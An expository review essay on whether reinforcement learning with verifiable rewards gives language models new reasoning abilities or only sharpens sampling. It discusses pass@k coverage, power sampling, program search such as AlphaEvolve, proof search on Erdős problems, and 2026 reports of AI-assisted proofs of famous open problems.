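Training may also have been too short or too narrow. Wen and colleagues cite a conjecture by Mingjie Liu and colleagues that earlier experiments used a single domain and stopped before the models had begun to explore. The falling coverage in the table doesn't rule this out, because training repeated the same 2,000 problems about 29 times (450 steps of 128 problems). A fair test would need more varied problems as well as more steps.

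Repeated training on the same problems does seem to be harmful. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 passes. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

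Chen and colleagues argue that the fall in coverage can hide new abilities. If one of eight training samples solves a problem, the model's success rate on it is probably high enough that 256 samples would almost certainly include a correct answer. Further training on that problem can't raise coverage, but it can make the model's responses less varied. When they trained only on problems that the model failed in all eight samples, coverage on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Their setup gives wrong answers a reward of −1, so the model could presumably learn to avoid failed approaches even without a correct answer to learn from.

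Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, while a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar pattern: GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4%. Some of these changes must be due to chance. A model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem solves it within 256 samples about 54% of the time, so two runs of the same model would disagree about that problem about half the time. A second run of the base model would show how many gains and losses to expect without training.

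*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the lost coverage to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, which are also the ones where repeated sampling helps most.

### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report that a different training procedure does extend what a model can solve. They first draw 256 samples for each training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solves. A teacher model then writes solutions to a few of these problems, and the student model trains on those solutions. Finally, they use GRPO to train the student on problems from a chosen range of difficulty. They run the whole procedure three times.

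Averaged across five models and three benchmarks, the method's coverage with 256 samples was 9.8 points higher than the base models' coverage, while ordinary RLVR's was 0.5 points lower. The teacher supplied 20 to 43 solutions per round, or 60 to 103 per model in total, so the method combines RLVR with a small amount of distillation. Cai and colleagues report no version with the teacher's solutions but without reinforcement learning, so it's unclear which of the two produced the gain.

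The baselines are a bigger problem. This study reports a pass@1 of 20.3% for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 76% for the base version of that model. A DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size scores 0% on the 2024 AIME with one sample, yet in the Gambit experiments it reached 55.8% on the difficult HMMT contest with a 256-sample vote. The evaluation probably cut responses short or failed to read many answers. If so, some of the gain may come from models learning to finish and format their answers. The study also gives two different pass@1 scores, 63.9% and 46.1%, for the same trained model on MATH-500.

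### Power sampling

If RLVR mainly sharpens a model, a similar effect should be possible without further training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get it with power sampling, which draws whole responses in proportion to p(y)^α, with α greater than 1. Here p(y) is the probability the model gives a complete response y, the product of its token probabilities.

Lowering the temperature to 1/α also favours likely text, but it raises each token's probability to the power α without accounting for what follows. Suppose a response can begin with opening A, which has probability 0.6 and leads to three equally likely endings, or opening B, which has probability 0.4 and leads to only one. At α = 2, power sampling squares the probability of each full response, so A gets a total weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 and B gets 0.4² = 0.16. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares the probabilities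 of the openings, which favours A by 0.36 to 0.16.

| | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling, α = 2 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 60% | 43% | 69% |
| Each ending of A | 20% | 14% | 23% |
| Opening B | 40% | 57% | 31% |

Power sampling helps if A is a tempting first step that leads to several doubtful arguments and B leads to one clear solution. It hurts if A's three endings are the same correct argument in different words, because it would favour B, whereas a majority vote would count the three together and return A's answer. Neither power sampling nor low temperature uses any information about which answer is correct.

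### How the sampler works

The exact probabilities are out of reach for real text, because computing them means adding up p(y)^α over every possible response. Karan and Du instead use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only compares two versions at a time:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/α.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
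3. The software keeps either the new version or the old one, according to the rule below.
4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another block, and the cycle repeats until the response is complete.

chance of keeping the new version = min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)])

Here q(new | old) is the chance of proposing the new version when the old one is in place. In the example with two openings, if the model rewrites the whole response by ordinary sampling, the rule simplifies to p(new)/p(old) at α = 2, capped at 1. When the current response ends in A, the model proposes B 40% of the time, and the software always accepts. When it ends in B, the model proposes A 60% of the time, and the software accepts half of those proposals, so the response switches 30% of the time. In the long run, B is in place 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3) = 57% of the time, as intended.

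With N rewrites per block, blocks of B tokens and responses of T tokens, the sampler generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as a single response, or 8.84 times as many in Karan and Du's MATH-500 runs. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made a version that ran up to 12.6 times faster, with comparable accuracy, by rewriting mainly around the points where the model is uncertain.

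### What power sampling gained

Karan and Du used α = 4 and compared power sampling with GRPO training on MATH problems. Every method returned one answer per question.

| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
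| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling, which needs no training, came within four points of GRPO on MATH-500 for both Qwen models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lowering the temperature alone, which takes less compute, produced 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained. Power sampling beat GRPO by a wide margin with Phi because of a poor GRPO training run, which hardly improved the model on MATH-500 and made it worse at programming.

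Power sampling also kept the base model's coverage. On MATH-500, it solved more problems than GRPO when both had several samples, and it matched the base model when both had many. The study doesn't compare power sampling with a vote over about nine ordinary samples, which would have used a similar number of tokens.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

In October 2026, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss reported in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that practical samplers don't produce the distribution they are designed to sample from. They ran Karan and Du's algorithm for 400 steps and found that, at high α, it rarely accepted a rewrite unless the rewrite was more likely than the existing text. The algorithm moved to one likely response and then stayed there.

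A faster sampler called Power-SMC extends many partial responses in parallel and copies the more likely ones. In a run with 64 partial responses, a few soon had nearly all the sampling weight, and the final responses had only six distinct beginnings among them.

Talwar and colleagues then built a simpler method that isn't designed to match the power distribution. It generates 16 low-temperature responses in parallel, and every 64 tokens it keeps the four most likely and copies them. This is essentially beam search scored by the model's own probabilities.

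| Model, on MATH-500 | Low temperature | Power-SMC | Best-of-N with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.4% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 41.7% | 46.6% | 45.6% |

The simple method reproduced at least 80% of Power-SMC's gain over low temperature for each model. But on GPQA it scored 1.5 to 3.2 points below Power-SMC. Ordinary best-of-N, which ranked finished responses by average token log-probability, scored slightly above Power-SMC on GPQA. Talwar and colleagues didn't include Karan and Du's sampler in these accuracy tests, so the case against it is based on how it behaved rather than on a direct comparison of scores.

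Sampling more closely from the power distribution might not improve results. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match this distribution closely, using the base model's log-probabilities as the reward and no answer key. Compared with low-temperature sampling, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose to 78.4% on MATH-500 and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA. Phi scored below Power-SMC on MATH-500. The plain Qwen model collapsed into very short responses, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole response. Existing samplers avoid this collapse only because they stay far from the power distribution.

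With gentler sharpening (α = 1.5), fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's coverage at large numbers of samples. Sharpening can therefore bring out solutions that the original model rarely writes, as long as it isn't too strong.

### Which choices training changes

Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on harder problems, also in October 2026. They trained three base models with GRPO and ran Karan and Du's sampler on the original base models. Ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6.

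| Benchmark | Base model | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0 | Power sampling | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.10% | 71.80% | 73.45% | 84.37% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 75.98% | 74.60% | 78.53% | 89.26% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.15% | 46.80% | 49.65% | 59.27% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 10.00% | 16.67% | 9.58% | 23.13% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.00% | 20.00% | 16.67% | 26.67% |
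| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 9.58% | 13.33% | 13.75% | 22.92% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 20.83% | 23.33% | 20.42% | 26.25% |

On MATH-500, power sampling gained 2.35 to 3.50 points over ordinary sampling, about a fifth to a quarter of what training gained. These gains look smaller than Karan and Du's partly because the baseline already used a fairly low temperature. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain, and the share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. A model gives repeated text a high probability, so a sampler that favors likely text can easily get stuck repeating it.

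Their main test located where in the responses the gain from training arose. At each step, the software compared the most likely next tokens from the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B, given the text so far. If the tokens differed, it used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model.

On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the two models differed at only about 4% of token positions. Using the trained model's tokens at those positions raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 18.44%. The trained model scored 19.32%, so the substitution recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%).

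The base model thus generated 96% of the tokens in solutions nearly as accurate as the trained model's, which suggests that it already had most of the necessary skills. But the responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model still chose about 250 tokens in each. The method also needs the trained model at every step to make those choices.

Simpler changes recovered much less. The trained model almost always begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start that way raised its pass@1 to 13.23%. Also using the base model's top token wherever the two models disagreed raised pass@1 to 14.74%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered it to 4.48%, although the trained model uses the word nearly six times per response. The base model could generate the word, but not reliably at the points where it was useful.

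A study of internal activity also suggests that RLVR changes which outputs a model selects. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR altered the probabilities of a model's outputs but left its internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors largely unchanged.

### Sampling as a replacement for training

Zhang and colleagues also measured coverage on the 120 AIME problems, in a separate and larger run.

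| Qwen3-4B | 1 sample | 16 samples | 64 samples | 128 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.26% | 31.02% | 43.29% | 52.50% | 61.64% |
| Trained model | 19.77% | 39.41% | 51.85% | 57.10% | 61.40% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.98% | 41.69% | 54.73% | 60.96% | 67.50% |

The base model caught up with the trained one at 256 samples, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. It would catch up sooner if the models were compared by tokens instead of samples, because its responses were half as long. With the tokens the trained model used for 128 responses, the base model could write about 256 and cover 61.6% of the problems, compared with 57.1% for the trained model.

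With borrowed tokens, coverage at 256 samples was 6.1 points higher than the trained model's, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0. It was 5.9 points higher than the base model's, but that interval includes zero. The trained model had therefore learned useful choices that didn't show up in its own coverage at 256 samples. The combined method runs both models for every token, so it takes more compute than either model alone for the same number of samples.

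Without a checker, extra samples were a poor replacement for training. Voting over 16 responses from the base model solved 20 of the 120 problems (16.7%). A single response from the trained model was right 19.3% of the time and used about an eighth as many tokens. Voting over 16 responses from the trained model solved 31 problems (25.8%).

### From small open models to frontier systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family. Wen and colleagues note that the cost of RLVR keeps most studies within that range. Results from these models are enough to show that a large rise in pass@1 after RLVR doesn't by itself mean that a model can solve new problems, but they don't establish the most that RLVR could achieve. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration and repeated interaction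 with an environment might produce new abilities.

The effect may also change with model size. *LUMOS* (2026) found that RLVR's advantage over training on example solutions was much smaller at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. *LUMOS* interprets this to mean that RLVR builds real ability in small models but mainly makes sampling more efficient in larger ones. Results from two model sizes are not enough to extend that trend to frontier systems.

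CurveShift compared newer models with older ones, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the models also differ in their base models and training data. A direct test needs hundreds of samples from the same model before and after RLVR, and the leading developers rarely release the version from before RLVR.

Task length also matters. Suppose a solution depends on 20 decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It has every skill the task requires, but only about one response in a million gets all 20 right. If training raises the success rate to 95% per decision, 36% of responses succeed. On a short contest problem, a few hundred samples can show that the base model already had the ability. On a task that takes hours of work, the same sharpening would look like a new ability, because nobody could draw enough samples to find it in the base model.

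## Reports from competitions and open problems

Controlled experiments rarely include problems that a model almost never solves, because measuring such low success rates takes too many samples. Laboratories have nonetheless used many model calls on a few famous problems of this kind. Their reports show what this can achieve, but most lack a control, such as the same model with fewer calls or the same number of calls without a search procedure.

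### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for a computer program whose output solves a mathematical problem. One such problem is to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each program outputs a list of centres and radii. A scorer rejects the list if any circles overlap or cross the edge of the square, and otherwise scores it by the sum of the radii.

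The procedure resembles the prompt searches described earlier, with programs in place of prompts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe AlphaEvolve's version:

1. A person writes instructions, a simple starting program and the scorer.
2. The software picks some of the better programs from its store and puts them in a prompt.
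3. The language model writes a changed version.
4. The scorer runs the new program. If it works and scores well, the software adds it to the store and the cycle repeats.

Keeping only the top-scoring programs could fill the store with near copies of one program, so AlphaEvolve also keeps programs that differ in features such as length, or develops several populations separately.

Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2024). Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three in a line. In the eight-dimensional grid with three possible values for each coordinate, which has 6,561 points, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points. The previous record was 496. The model wrote a short function that ranks the points, and a fixed program added them in that order, skipping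 any that would put three in a line. The search took on the order of a million samples.

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues presented in 2025, can change whole files of code. It found a way to arrange 593 spheres in eleven dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The previous record was 592. Google DeepMind has not said how many programs it took to find this arrangement.

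### Plain sampling on the same budget

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared code evolution with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, a comparison that had been missing. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. One simple method draws independent programs and keeps the best. The other generates programs in batches and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, whatever their scores. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem.

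Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in batches did so on six. The table covers the five problems where a higher number is better.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
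| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres, 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so small differences mean little. The results are good evidence that ShinkaEvolve's elaborate rules for choosing programs add little at this budget. They are weaker evidence about AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget and more expert help. None of the $20 searches came close to 593 spheres, and they can't show whether independent sampling would reach that number with more money.

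How people set up a problem sometimes mattered more than the search. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as placing circles at the corners. ShinkaEvolve reached its published record in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, where lower is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months setting up problems, working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

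The choice of model may matter less on some of these problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini each beat AlphaEvolve's published score on a circle-packing problem. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b also beat that score after 50 extra rounds.

Gideoni and colleagues also used program search to design systems of model calls for AIME questions. A plain majority vote beat every system the searches picked. As in prompt search, scores on a small set of questions were noisy, so the searches had picked candidates that scored well by luck.

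### Proof search on Erdős problems

A proof checker can only accept or reject, so it gives an evolutionary search much less information than a circle-packing scorer, whose scores distinguish a good arrangement from a slightly better one. To address this, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, had a cheaper model compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The software turned these comparisons into chess-style ratings and used them to decide which proofs to develop. The system could also call AlphaProof, a trained theorem prover, to fill gaps.

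They ran it on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, all stated in Lean. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. The system stopped after 3,000 rounds if it had no proof. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars, but the system tried about 39 problems for every one it solved. If failed searches cost as much as successful ones, the cost per solution was therefore far higher.

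Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried a much simpler system on the nine solved problems. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro worked separately. Each wrote a proof, read Lean's error messages, revised, and left notes for its next round. This system also solved all nine, so neither the shared store nor AlphaProof was essential, although they saved money on the hardest problems.

The comparison favours the elaborate system because it covers only problems that system had already solved. The simple system might have solved some of the remaining 344. Each copy of the model in the simple system also uses error messages and earlier notes, which plain repeated sampling does not, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the nine problems independent attempts would have solved.

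Lean was also indispensable, because it rejects proofs with gaps. In failed searches, the model often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into an unproved lemma that restated it in slightly different words. It also cited nonexistent lemmas as established results. However, Lean accepted proofs of two statements that used the wrong notion of density, and people had to correct the statements before the system solved the intended problems.

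### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The example pairs provide a partial check on a proposed rule, much like the example tests that AlphaCode used to discard programs.

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt described a system in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* in which GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and the software used the ones that reproduced the puzzle's examples. The system solved half of the public test puzzles. It needed both the many attempts and the examples to check them against.

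Results for OpenAI's o3 give a better idea of what extra samples add. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competition, reported that o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Using about 170 times as many samples roughly halved the error rate. Even with six samples, o3, a stronger model than GPT-4o, scored above the 50% that GPT-4o reached with thousands, although on a different set of puzzles.

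Later entries revised their programs instead of only sampling more of them. According to the foundation's review of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per task. A system from Poetiq, built on the same model, tested and refined its solutions and scored 54% at about $31 per task. Since the weights were the same, the 23-point gain came from the added procedure and the extra computation. Nobody reported what independent samples would have scored at $31 per task. In February 2026, Google reported that a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77.1% without an outside refinement system.

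### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad requires proofs, so a system can't vote on final answers as the AIMO 3 entries did. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that a version of Gemini called Deep Think had solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit. The official graders gave it 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI reported that former medallists had given the same score to an experimental model.

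According to Google's announcement, Deep Think explores several solutions at once and combines them before it answers. The announcement also mentions new reinforcement learning for multi-step reasoning, a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and general advice in the prompt. Google did not publish the score with a single line of reasoning, so it is unclear how much the parallel exploration contributed to the medal.

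Yichen Huang and Lin Yang came closer to a controlled test with models that anyone could use. In their system, the model writes a proof, looks for errors in it and revises it, and the software accepts the proof only after it has passed the model's check several times in a row. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system also solved five of the six problems. The same model earned only 31.6% of the points when it generated 32 solutions per problem and chose the best itself. However, the two methods did not have equal compute, because the system could continue until a proof passed, while the baseline stopped at 32 solutions.

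### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

In 2026, AI systems moved from contest problems to some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the fullest account of how much computation one of these questions took. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's system proved that, in three dimensions, a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

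On 1 September, OpenAI gave groups of agents all the open Millennium Prize problems and several others. Some groups received the versions of Navier–Stokes that require a proof that the flow stays smooth, and others the versions that require a disproof. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier problems, a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others.

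The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes executives who put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, though OpenAI used a different, internal model.

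The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages, so these 10,000 agents were not independent samples and the formula for coverage doesn't apply to them. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the effort, so the model was not strictly fixed. Lean played a smaller part than in the Erdős searches. GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean in the 17 hours after the agents found it, so Lean confirmed the result but did not guide the search as it did for Tsoukalas and colleagues.

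Some of the credit belongs to mathematicians outside OpenAI. According to Quanta Magazine, the work relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, which differed radically from the methods most others were using.

### Results with less disclosure

A large search is not always necessary. In May, OpenAI (2026) used a general-purpose reasoning model to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which held that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. The model used ideas from algebraic number theory to find arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. OpenAI states that it had not built a system around the model to search through proof strategies. The model may still have tried many approaches within its chain of thought.

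Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him explaining that he set out to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and found the right setting for them. Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) puts the formal proof at about 17 million lines. Alpöge did not disclose how much computing power was used, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out.

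An earlier attempt by Claude had failed, although Anthropic reports that it raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. A better model, Alpöge's guidance and other new results may all have contributed to the later success. His timeline of the advances behind the proof starts with an OpenAI result from October.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the proof of the local smoothing conjecture in October. According to the conjecture, waves can't stay extremely focused for long. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that the models produced the final proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, but it doesn't give the number of attempts, the number of agents or the cost. The length of the search can't be inferred from those dates, and there is no basis for crediting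 the proof to repeated sampling.

The same caution applies to VP ≠ VNP, which concerns formulas built from additions and multiplications. It implies that one such formula, the permanent of a matrix, cannot be calculated efficiently over ordinary numbers, although the nearly identical determinant can. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a proof with 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI published its own 3 hours and 47 minutes later. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) adds that the proofs share some ideas but differ in key steps. That article doesn't mention the number of attempts or agents, or the cost.

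A single lucky sample is a less likely explanation when two companies have each produced a proof. The timing is weaker evidence, since one company may have hurried to publish after the other. We also can't tell from two successes how often either system fails.

### Why a proof can't divide the credit

A checked proof of an open problem is in some ways better evidence than a benchmark score. The system can't have memorised a solution that nobody had written, and a long valid proof is not a lucky guess. The proof shows that the whole system, including the people who guided it, could solve the problem at least once.

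Readers can infer almost nothing about a model's success rate per attempt from a single published proof unless they know how many attempts the model made. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of proving a theorem and tries once, while another has a 0.01% chance per attempt and makes 10,000 independent attempts. The first succeeds 50% of the time and the second 63% of the time, so a proof is about equally likely from either.

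Laboratories also announce successes more prominently than failures. When OpenAI published ten results on open problems, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). He added that it had not spent much on each problem. The failures therefore don't show the limit of what the model could do, but any estimate of its success rate would have to count them.

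Even complete records might not show how much of a gain came from the model and how much from the checker. Suppose a system produces a correct proof 10% of the time and recognises a correct proof 20% of the time, for an overall success rate of 2%. A better model raises the production rate to 50%, and a better checker raises the recognition rate to 80%. Together they raise the overall rate to 40%, a gain of 38 points. The better model alone would have added 8 points and the better checker alone 6. The other 24 points appear only when both improve, so they can't be credited to either one alone.

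Researchers could measure these effects by rerunning a system with one part changed, such as fewer agents, an older model or no checker. Tsoukalas and colleagues did this when they tested a simple system, as did OpenAI when it measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation. Both tests used problems that an AI system had already solved, so they can show what solving those problems required but not how often the same effort would succeed on a new one.
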